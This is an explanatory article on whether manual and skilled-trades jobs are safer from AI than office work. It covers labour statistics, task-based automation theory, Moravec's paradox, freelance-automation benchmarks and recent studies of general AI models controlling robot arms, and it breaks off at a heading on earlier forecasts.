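# Automation and the future of manual and trades work as AI advances on office work

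## Physical work, knowledge work and what automation does to each

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people used to do. For most of its history, it mainly affected physical work, which requires moving, handling or altering things, or being bodily present. Since the early 2020s, AI systems built on language have taken over a growing part of knowledge work such as accounting, programming and legal drafting, which produces information and can be done on a computer. Robots have also improved, but they still struggle with manual tasks in places that change from day to day. Many people conclude that physical jobs are now safer, and some advise displaced office workers to learn a trade.

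### Lower-skill manual work and the skilled trades

Physical jobs differ a great deal in how people get into them. Lower-skill manual work needs little formal training. Hand packers, who wrap goods for shipment or bag groceries, usually need no credential and at most a month of training, according to *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook. Cleaners, delivery drivers and many kitchen workers also belong in this group. "Lower-skill" describes what an employer asks of a new recruit, and the work may still be hard for a person or a machine.

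Skilled trades take years to learn, often through an apprenticeship, and often require a licence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, electricians' apprenticeships typically last four or five years and combine about 2,000 hours of paid work a year with classes in electrical theory, mathematics and the electrical code. Most states then require electricians to pass a test. Plumbers follow a similar route, while heating technicians more often begin with a vocational certificate.

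The table shows the size of some of these occupations, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupation | US employees, May 2025 | Median hourly pay | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand packer | 560,000 | $17.44 | No credential, up to a month of training |
| Janitor or building cleaner | 2,210,000 | $17.71 | No credential, training on the job |
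| Delivery driver (light truck) | 983,000 | $21.57 | High school diploma |
| Electrician | 757,000 | $30.38 | Apprenticeship, and a licence in most states |
| Plumber or pipefitter | 466,000 | $30.67 | Apprenticeship, and a licence in most states |
| Heating and cooling technician | 410,000 | $29.33 | Vocational certificate |
| All occupations | 155,500,000 | $24.51 | |

The survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up a larger share of some trades than of others. Counting them raises the number of electricians to about 821,000.

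The best-known trades are small. Electricians, plumbers and heating technicians together make up about 1.6 million employees, or roughly one in a hundred. A broader definition of the trades, covering everyone in construction, mining, installation, maintenance and repair, raises the figure to 12.5 million, though that includes workers who need little training, such as building labourers and tyre fitters. Lower-skill manual work employs more people, with about 25 million, including some supervisors, in food preparation and serving, the cleaning of buildings and grounds, and the moving of goods by hand. Office and administrative support, which is only one part of knowledge work, employs 17.8 million.

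### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, divides jobs the same way. Its *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists shutting off water or steam with a valve key separately from laying underground pipe, and rates the importance of each. A plumber also prices jobs for customers, which is knowledge work. Janitors mop floors and clean restrooms, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Janitors and Building Cleaners* also lists ordering supplies, making small repairs and telling a manager when the building needs a large one.

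When a machine takes over one of a job's tasks, the effect on the job depends on what work remains and how much of it customers want. If little work remains, the job shrinks. If automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable, employers may want more people to do them. The job often keeps its title while its tasks change.

Warehouses and shops show more than one of these outcomes at once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of hand packers to fall by 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, because packaging equipment reduces their manual tasks and customers bag their own goods at self-checkout. It expects the number of machine feeders, who load material into equipment, to fall by 13 percent. But it expects the number of stockers and order fillers to grow by 9 percent, or about 250,000 jobs, because online orders require someone to collect goods from the shelves. All three occupations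 are physical and require little training.

A machine does not have to copy a worker to take over the worker's tasks. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane pointed out that cash machines replaced much of bank tellers' work, even though the machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the notes. The United States still had about 329,000 tellers in May 2025.

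### Routine and non-routine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which shaped two decades of thinking about automation, sorted tasks by whether they were manual or cognitive and whether they were routine or non-routine. It used "routine" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that a machine can accomplish the task by following explicit programmed rules. The paper classed driving through city traffic as non-routine, though it may feel routine to a commuter, because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for it.

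Together, the two lines divide tasks into four kinds. Each example job below consists largely of one kind, and is listed with the effect that the three economists expected computers to have.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bank teller: computers replace much of the work | Lawyer: computers make the worker more productive |
| Manual | Assembly-line worker: machines replace much of the work | Janitor: little effect either way |

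Plumbers fit the non-routine manual cell well, though the paper does not use them as an example. A plumber opens a wall without knowing what is behind it, and works out by eye and by feel which joint is leaking. Lawyers sit in the non-routine cognitive cell, because persuading a judge or drafting an argument has no fixed procedure either. Both know how to do things that they could not fully explain, a point Autor and colleagues took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A programmer cannot code rules that the expert cannot state, so both plumbers and lawyers looked safe from automation.

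Both the lawyer and the plumber were safe from automation, but in different ways. Computers gave the lawyer faster searches and better information, which made the lawyer's judgment more valuable. They did little to help or replace the plumber.

An important exception is that a manual task that seems to need a flexible eye and hand can become routine if someone first simplifies the surroundings. Autor and colleagues credited this idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1960 described control of the environment as a substitute for flexibility. A factory can present every windscreen to a robot at the same height and angle, but a plumber has to work on a home's pipes wherever they are. Conditions also differ within a trade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that wiring a new building is often simpler than electrical maintenance in an old one, because the cables are still within easy reach.

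To test their scheme, Autor and colleagues matched government descriptions of job content to US employment from 1960 to 1998. They ranked groups of workers by how much of each kind of task their jobs involved in 1960, set that year's average at the 50th percentile, and tracked how the average moved. By 1998 it had risen to about 59 for non-routine analytic tasks and 62 for non-routine tasks involving other people. The average for routine cognitive tasks rose to 53 by 1970, then fell to 44 as computers spread. The shifts were strongest in the industries that computerised fastest, which supports their explanation.

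Non-routine manual work, the cell of the grid that includes plumbing, fell from 50 to 41. Computers are very unlikely to have caused most of this decline, since the largest drop came in the 1960s, before most offices had them, and three-quarters of that drop came from employment moving between industries. But the decline is a reason not to read too much into the grid, because work that machines can't do can still become a smaller part of the economy.

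The whole argument also depended on the fact that, in 2003, people had to program computers with explicit instructions. Autor and colleagues knew this, and wrote that complex cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. They mentioned software that learns from patterns, but said it had so far played little part. Today's AI systems do learn this way, from very large numbers of examples, so nobody has to state the rules of a good contract before a machine can draft one. People still know more than they can put into words, as Polanyi observed, but this no longer protects lawyers' work from automation as it did.

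### The older pattern and its reversal

The grid covers four decades. A team of economists including Bryan Seegmiller of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management studied a much longer period, in work summarised by Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). They collected patents from 1850 to 2024 and used a language model to describe the tasks in census occupations for each decade. They counted a task as exposed to a technology when the text of the patent closely matched the task's description.

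Manual tasks were by far the most exposed to technology from the mid-nineteenth century onward. Over the twentieth century, technology on balance favoured jobs that paid more, required more education or employed more women, including clerical work. It hurt lower-paid, middle-skilled jobs in fields such as manufacturing and transport, which mostly employed men. Computers began to increase the exposure of cognitive tasks around the middle of the century, but manual tasks remained more exposed overall.

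When the researchers then simulated the effect of AI over the next five to ten years, the pattern reversed. Demand fell for clerical, technical and managerial jobs relative to manual ones, and jobs needing an average level of education lost the most. Seegmiller thinks this continues a fifty-year trend rather than marking a sudden break.

A relative increase means that physical jobs would make up a larger share of the remaining jobs, but their number might not rise. The result also comes from a simulation based on past relationships between patents and employment, and AI may behave differently from earlier technologies. The result is a good reason to doubt that the twentieth-century pattern will simply continue, but a much weaker reason for a young person to choose plumbing.

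### Exposure is not job loss

Exposure generally means how far a technology's capabilities overlap with an occupation's tasks or abilities. Researchers have built several indices of it. A high score is not a forecast of unemployment, though news stories often present it as one. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared two widely used AI indices across 754 US occupations and stressed that both describe technical potential. One is based on whether a language model could reduce the time a task takes. Neither measures whether employers have adopted the technology or whether anyone has lost a job.

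Several steps separate a high score on an index of exposure to robots from the loss of a job. A janitor's job, for example, might score high because machines exist that can scrub floors. The machine must also be feasible in the particular building, with its stairs, loose cables and chairs left in the corridor. It must then be profitable, which depends on its price, the cost of setting it up and supervising it, and the wages it saves. A cleaning contractor must then adopt it, and contractors may wait years for a lease to end or for room in the budget. Even after adoption, job loss occurs only if the contractor cuts the janitor's hours instead of having the janitor spend more time on restrooms and repairs.

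The same score on a single task can point to decline in one job and growth in another, depending on what else the worker does. In earlier work on the years 2014 to 2023, Seegmiller and his colleagues found that employers wanted fewer workers where AI could replace most of a job's tasks. Where it could replace only some of them, the effect on employment was positive, because workers could put their effort into the rest. Kellogg Insight reports that their longer record, from 1910 onward, shows much the same for technology in general.

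Low AI exposure scores need to be read as carefully as high ones, because an index built around language models or other AI applications covers only what those systems can do. Yu notes that robotics and software that manages workers may still matter in occupations where AI exposure is low. A hand packer's low score, for example, does not account for the effect of conveyor belts on the job.

### Moravec's paradox

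The grid put the lawyer and the plumber in the same column, but the roboticist Moravec had already given a reason to separate them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. Moravec's paradox, as this became known, is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for them.

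Moravec's paradox fits the present gap between AI in offices and robots in homes, and it explains why the length of training is a poor guide to how soon a machine can do a job. A janitor learns the job in weeks, but much of it depends on abilities that every healthy adult has and that engineers have found very hard to reproduce. Moravec was describing the machines of the time, however, and did not regard the difficulty as permanent. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he forecast that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the following decade could give robots the senses and movement of a reptile.

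Three views of what comes next start from these facts. The first is that physical jobs will stay safer than office jobs because machines cannot yet handle varied manual work. The second is that robots will soon automate that work too. The third is that the trades cannot absorb everyone leaving offices, whatever robots turn out to do.

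## The view that physical jobs are safer from AI than office jobs

Much of the best-known advice to learn a trade comes from people who build AI or sell the equipment for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI systems, said in a podcast interview in June 2025 that machines would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Legal Cheek (2025) reported that he expected employers to stop needing paralegals much sooner. His point was about timing, however, as he also said that AI could eventually surpass people at virtually everything, according to NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns*.

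Mike Rowe, a television host who promotes the skilled trades, said at a US senator's AI summit in July 2025 that Americans had spent 15 years telling children to learn to code. Now, he said, "AI's coming for the coders. They're not coming for the welders." Axios quoted his remarks in *Blue-collar revenge*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, bases his view on the demand for people to build data centres, which use his company's chips, rather than on the limits of robots. In September 2025 he said that the new economy would need hundreds of thousands of electricians and plumbers, according to Fore (2025), in *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang says electricians and plumbers will be needed*. He returned to the theme at Davos in January 2026, and on 10 May he told tradespeople "this is your time" in a graduation speech at Carnegie Mellon University. Bove (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s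 message to electricians and plumbers*, pointed out that the people who build data centres have no guarantee of a job once the work is finished.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds only part of this view. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though a year later he had softened his account of office work. Asked in February 2026 what a 25-year-old should do, he suggested work centred on people and work in the physical world, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. But a month earlier he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a move to physical work "may buy some time", and that he worried it would not be much.

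The argument that physical jobs are safer from AI than office jobs has five premises. If true, some could protect physical jobs permanently, while others would only delay their automation.

### AI already does much office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of this premise because it uses jobs that clients paid for. It collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and web games. The original freelancers took 29 hours on average to complete each project, and half of the projects cost $200 or more.

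An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

| Date | Best system tested | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
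| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The failures in 2025 were often crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Part of the later improvement came from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. But better conditions probably do not explain most of the latest jump. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 17.9% for the model's immediate predecessor.

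The 41.3% score is not the share of office jobs that AI can do, because the index leans towards design and multimedia and leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a very high score would not show that AI can replace whole professions, because each project comes with a complete brief and everything needed to finish it. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. AI had also caused no material rise in US unemployment by July 2026, according to Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics (Fortune, 2026).

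Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because they claim only that physical jobs are safer than office jobs. AI does a large and growing share of office tasks from start to finish, and robots do nothing similar in homes or on building sites. The result also holds outside multimedia work. On GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, expert judges rated the best model's work as good as a professional's or better on 74% of tasks by February 2026. The premise is therefore sound, but it concerns only office work. Plumbers have become safer relative to paralegals because paralegals have become less safe, and that does not show how long plumbers will stay safe.

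### Software spreads faster than machines

Customers around the world can start using a better AI model the day a company releases it, but someone has to build, ship, install and repair every robot. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes robots as "rivalrous" and AI algorithms as non-rivalrous. A robot cleaning one office cannot clean another at the same time, whereas thousands of firms can use one model at once.

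Software still costs money to run. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project, close to the $200 that clients had paid for the median project. Offices can also be slow to change, and Amodei expects some firms to take years to adopt AI. But prices can fall quickly. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version, and customers could switch without replacing any office equipment.

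More seriously, having to build machines one by one has never stopped them from spreading. Amodei points out that about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a low single-digit percentage do now. Tractors and combine harvesters also had to be manufactured, delivered and repaired. The need for hardware is therefore only a reason to expect a delay in automating physical work. That delay could shrink as robots become common, because a robot that a customer already owns may need only a software update to gain a new skill.

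### Records of skilled movement are scarce

Language models learned from an enormous supply of text that people had already written for other reasons. There is no comparable record of physical work, such as how much force it takes to loosen a rusted nut. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "100,000-year data gap". In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, he estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train large models.

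Companies are now trying to collect the missing robot data. Scale AI, which supplies training data, gathered more than 100,000 hours of it in a single year, or about 11 years' worth, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. If one such company doubled its collection every year, it would take about 13 years to accumulate 100,000 years of data. If it multiplied its collection by ten each year, it would take about five. These examples are not forecasts, but they show how much the length of the delay depends on the pace of collection.

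Robots may also need much less data than this comparison implies. An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling objects, and a robot can draw on models that have already learned about the world from text and pictures. General-purpose models are also improving at robot control. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%.

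Goldberg replies that online video and simulation do not capture fine dexterity, van der Hoeven reports in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*. A video of a plumber tightening a joint shows where the hand went but not how hard it pressed or when the thread began to bind. For the same reason, a robot that does well in simulation may not do well on a real pipe.

Roboticists disagree about what to do about the shortage of data. Some want to collect far more, and others want to rely on conventional engineering, in which people design and program robots for particular jobs. Goldberg does not think the gap is permanent, and titled his August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics* "Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year 'Data Gap'". The shortage is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind chatbots, but that reason weakens as more robots go to work and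 record what they do.

### Evolution refined movement for longer than abstract reasoning

One explanation for Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than abstract reasoning, comes from evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been doing mathematics for only a few thousand. Natural selection has therefore had far longer to improve the parts of the brain that control a hand than those that solve equations, so engineers trying to match the hand have more to catch up with.

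Schaal, building on an essay by Ege Erdil, made this explanation measurable. The premise is that long selection for a skill makes people similarly good at it. Almost every healthy adult can pick up a cup, and the best are hardly better than the average, whereas mathematicians and programmers differ enormously in ability. Large differences between people suggest that evolution has not brought most human brains close to their best at a skill, which makes them easier for a machine to beat, while small differences suggest that ordinary human performance is already very good.

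To apply the idea, Schaal had three AI models score about 19,000 tasks from O*NET. The models scored each task from 0 to 2 on how much trained workers differ in performing it, with 2 meaning the most automatable. The instructions gave routine blood draws as an example of a 0 and designing trading strategies as an example of a 2. The models also scored how much digital data exists for the task, how much unspoken know-how it takes, and how large an advantage the human brain has over neural networks. Schaal averaged the four scores, and construction and maintenance came out among the least exposed kinds of work.

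This is weaker evidence that plumbers' jobs are safe from AI than it looks. Schaal's instructions to the models gave household plumbing repair as an example of a task on which the human brain keeps a large advantage. The low scores for similar work may partly reflect that example, and Schaal acknowledges that the examples could have influenced the results. Workers can also perform alike for reasons unrelated to evolution. Two trained clerks copying the same form into a spreadsheet will produce almost the same result, yet a computer can easily do that task.

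Driving is harder for the evolutionary argument to explain. It depends on sight and quick reactions, which are very old abilities, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes self-driving vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment. Robots in general still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places not arranged for machines. One possible explanation is that a car has to avoid touching objects, while a plumber has to push, twist and pull on objects that resist. Roads also have lanes, signs and rules, unlike the space under a sink.

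With that answer, the argument still holds for handling objects, but it does not show that the human advantage is permanent. Evolution explains why some abilities are hard to copy and roughly which ones will take longest, but engineers may still copy them, or may not need to, since a combine harvester does not move like a farm worker. The argument supports expecting a delay, possibly a long one, but does not predict its length.

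### Licences, liability and customers slow replacement

The remaining reasons could still hold even if a robot did the work perfectly. Many trades require licences, and building codes set out how wiring and pipes must be installed. If a pipe joint fails and floods the flat below, somebody has to pay for the damage, and insurers may prefer a licensed person to be responsible. Some customers also want a person in the house who can explain what went wrong. Ozge Demirci of Imperial College London told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Will AI Take Your Job?*, that jobs relying on in-person presence, manual skill or nuanced human interaction are much less likely to disappear soon.

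Several of these protections also cover office workers. Lawyers need licences, accountants can be liable for their mistakes, and many clients would rather talk to a person. If rules and preferences are strong enough to protect plumbers, they should also help lawyers, so they do little to show that physical work is safer. Amodei is also sceptical that the human touch will protect many jobs, since companies already use AI for customer service and many people say they find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist.

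Supporters of this view reply that a plumber's customer needs work done at a particular address and someone accountable for the result. A legislature would probably want evidence from many homes before letting an unsupervised machine work on gas pipes or live wires. But the law could also allow one licensed plumber to supervise several robots, which would eliminate many jobs even if the licence requirement remained. Customers' preference for a human plumber also has limits, since someone with a blocked toilet at two in the morning may take whichever can come first.

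Of the five premises, only rules and preferences could therefore give physical jobs a lasting advantage. That advantage would hold only while lawmakers keep the rules and customers are willing to pay more to have a person do the work, and it may protect only some current workers.

### A plumber in an old house and a packer in a warehouse

People who recommend physical work mostly name plumbers, electricians and welders. They rarely mention packers, for whom the arguments about data, evolution and rules are much weaker.

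According to Goldberg, one way to address the shortage of robot training data is to collect it from robots as they work in commercial settings. Warehouses suit this well because a robot there can pick up thousands of items from similar bins under the same lights, and every success or dropped box becomes a record for training the next version. A plumber may visit several houses in a day, each with different pipes and a different history of bad repairs. To collect as much data about old plumbing, a company would need robots good enough for homeowners to let them in, but it would need that data to make the robots good enough.

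Packing and plumbing both rely on evolved hand skills, but packing is easier to automate because a warehouse owner can simplify the surroundings, as Herbert Simon suggested, until a suction cup can do the work of fingers. Plumbers work in places like home kitchens, which nobody will rebuild to make a leaking joint easier for a robot to reach.

Packers' jobs aren't protected by licensing rules, and packers never meet the customers who open the parcels. Their mistakes also do less damage than a plumber's, since the loss from a badly packed vase is limited to its price, while a badly fitted pipe can ruin a ceiling.

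The case for physical jobs being safer covers some lower-skill manual work as well as skilled trades. The arguments from data and evolution apply almost as well to cleaners in private homes, who need no licence, as to plumbers, because the furniture and belongings are arranged differently in every home. They apply less well to an electrician wiring forty identical flats in a new building, since much of the work is the same from one flat to the next. However, the electrician's licence may keep them on the site even after a machine can pull the cable.

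## The view that robots will soon follow AI into physical work

Much of the protection for physical jobs comes from the delay between advances in AI and advances in robots. People who expect robots to follow AI soon accept this, but think AI will shorten the delay. Its length matters a great deal for the skilled trades, because an office worker who starts an electrician's apprenticeship in 2027 may not finish it until 2031 or 2032.

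### From remote work to operating machines

The argument assumes an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely through a computer. No such AI exists yet, although the best current AI completes about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some remote jobs already involve moving things. People drive cranes, fly drones and perform surgery by remote control, and the machines receive only a stream of commands. An AI that could do every remote job could send those commands too, after learning each machine as a new operator does.

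Existing robots can also do more than their current software allows. The household robot NEO, made by 1X, has loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. It has the same motors and hands when it works alone, so better software could make it more useful without new parts. Robots may not need human-like hands. People farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

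Supporters of this view have used O*NET to sort the work that heavy industry depends on. They estimate that more than half of it either can be done without a body or would no longer be necessary. Another 6% is operating vehicles and machines, and 8% is inspecting things or reading instruments. About a third requires movement and dexterity, and half of that is in factories, which owners can rearrange to suit machines.

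An AI that could do engineers' office work could design better robots for the remaining third. It could also lay out new buildings so that robots can reach the pipes and cables. The limit would then be how fast factories could build the robots, and supporters expect production to take years rather than decades.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which comes close to assuming its conclusion. If "every remote job" includes driving a crane from another room, then an AI that can do every remote job can drive cranes by definition. But the tests people use to track AI's progress at remote work don't include operating cranes, and an AI could pass all of them without being able to tighten a bolt. Researchers have to measure whether skill at office work carries over to controlling machines, and they began to do so in 2026.

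Even supporters of this view expect people to keep doing some physical work, such as repairs done by feel, in cramped places, on older equipment made for human hands, which include a good deal of plumbing.

### The comparison with horses and cars

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts the effects of new technology, expects humanoid robots to replace human labour as cars replaced horses. According to its essay *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs?* (2026), horses went from providing most road travel to a tiny fraction of it in fifteen years. The essay proposes judging robots by how many tasks they do per hour per dollar. RethinkX expects robots to take over a job one task at a time, so that at first they seem to be helping the worker.

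The comparison shows how quickly buyers can switch once a machine is better and cheaper, but not when a robot will become better and cheaper at any particular task. A car only had to carry people and goods along roads, while a humanoid would have to do thousands of different tasks. RethinkX also writes that robots are approaching the cost of human labour in much of the world, but its essay gives no figures to support this.

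### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much AI helps people who know little about robots. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. Both had to make their robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. They first used the manufacturer's controller, then a program they wrote themselves, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

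The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got its robot to retrieve the ball on its own.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. On the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. Less than a year earlier, the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361, so the model alone was about 20 times faster than the faster team.

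Claude still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and tried to knock it back, but could not control it well enough. People steering the robot by hand had managed this, after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting. Claude succeeded at finding the right connection and writing short programs, which is knowledge work, but failed when it had to move an object. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that AI can do much of a robot programmer's job, but weak evidence about whether it can do a packer's job.

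### General AI models in control of robot arms

Robotics companies often train purpose-built models on recordings of robots doing tasks. Researchers have recently tried connecting a general AI model, the kind people use for writing and programming, directly to a robot arm. The model uses camera images to choose where to move the gripper, then uses new images of the result to choose the next move.

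*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported poor first results for general models on simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model finished 5.5% of its attempts, and many models finished none.

Two months later, in September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each of 42 simulated tasks. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 purpose-built models on the test's public ranking. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same controls. Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks.

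| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects by a verbal description | 30% | 0.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra did well on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do, and badly on those where the hard part was moving precisely. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. The lower half of the table is more relevant to plumbing.

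By November general models had a much larger lead. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) let general models write and run code while controlling the robot. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, against 51% for the best purpose-built model. They also cite *Astranomy*, a study for NVIDIA by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, in which GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8%.

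The Apple team then used Claude Opus 5.5 to control real robot arms in 108 trials of 12 tasks, such as nesting cups, sorting tools and pushing cubes into a row with a spatula. It succeeded in 104, while two leading purpose-built models succeeded in 49 and 30. The conditions favoured Opus somewhat, because the researchers let it recover from controller errors that ended the other models' attempts. Opus was also slow. All three models put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time, but Opus took 182 seconds on average, including 138 seconds of reasoning, while the purpose-built models took 26 and 30.

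Other tests on real robots went worse. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 40% of attempts on real robots and 11.1% of attempts at simulated tasks that required precise alignment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on six tasks with a two-armed robot, allowing at most 40 actions per attempt. The best model had an average score of 48%, including credit for partial progress, and rarely finished a task. In 180 attempts at standing up bottles, the models got one bottle upright in six attempts and never got two upright.

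Some of this gap comes from the test conditions. Opus 5.5 scored 25.3% on 30 RoboLab tasks in *Astranomy* but 82.8% on all 120 with Apple's software. Leet and colleagues think a higher limit on actions would almost certainly have raised completion rates. But even the best results involved light objects within easy reach of the arm, and none of the real-robot trials included opening a wall or loosening a seized valve.

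Robot control improved along with the general models, which is the most important finding for the argument from remote work. With the same Apple software, success on RoboLab-120 rose from 35.2% with Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics before Project Fetch's second phase. Skill at remote work seems to carry over to controlling robots, at least in tabletop tasks.

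If AI's skill at office work carries over further to physical work, it could spread quickly among existing robots. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a general model runs in a data centre and is not tuned to one kind of robot, so it could control any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or chips. But few homes have a robot that could hold a wrench.

### How AI could speed up robotics

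AI could also shorten the delay by doing the work of robotics engineers, much of which is knowledge work. It has made the clearest progress in writing control code. *CaP-X* (March 2026) reported that 12 models wrote better robot programs when people supplied ready-made building blocks. By November, the strongest models in tests by Bagherieh and colleagues performed best without ready-made routines for grasping and placing, though weaker models still benefited from them.

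Better simulation would let robots practise many more tasks without breaking anything, and improving simulators mostly takes programming and physics, which suit AI. AI models can already use simulators to train robot controllers. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours to train controllers for legged robots. Newer models did better than older ones, but none produced a controller that could get a collapsed humanoid to stand.

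AI could also ease the shortage of robot data. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) explains that this data is hard to reuse because it is tied to particular hardware. A general model that completes a task slowly could produce recordings without a human operator, and engineers could use them to train a smaller, faster model. General models may also need fewer recordings. When Bagherieh and colleagues let a model keep notes and code from earlier attempts, practice on each of 42 simulated two-armed tasks raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%.

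There is much less evidence that AI can design better robot bodies. Anthropic cautioned after the first Project Fetch that designing and building new hardware is a different problem from controlling existing hardware.

### Physical tests, touch and factories

An AI can rewrite a robot's program in seconds, but someone still has to test it on the real robot, which Zhang and colleagues found slow and hard to scale. Astra's unsafe movements damaged their equipment, and they stopped after 33 recorded trials. A robot plumber would need even longer tests, since a bad joint may not leak until the following winter.

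Running a large model for every movement is also slow and uses a lot of computing. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested managed fewer than one. A separate fast controller can do the balancing, but even controlling a robot arm takes a lot of computing. In 50 attempts at simulated tasks, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) used 1.13 billion tokens (the small units of data a model processes), or about 23 million per attempt.

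Giving robots a sense of touch may take longer than making them faster. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity, because it depends on about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand, which current training methods leave out. Supporters reply that people with numbed fingertips can still pick up a full glass, if clumsily. Zhou and colleagues also found that Astra could use readings from touch sensors to correct its movements. The argument about numbed fingertips works best when the robot can see what it is doing, and a heating technician reaching behind a boiler often can't.

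Factories would then have to build the robots. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Two American companies, Figure and 1X, have factories that can make about 10,000 a year and plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. But 100,000 robots would be only one for every 250 Americans in lower-skill manual work. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building more, since startups developing robot models or humanoids have raised at least $18.7 billion, according to figures in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. Carmakers also show that industry can produce complicated machines by the million.

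### Earlier forecasts

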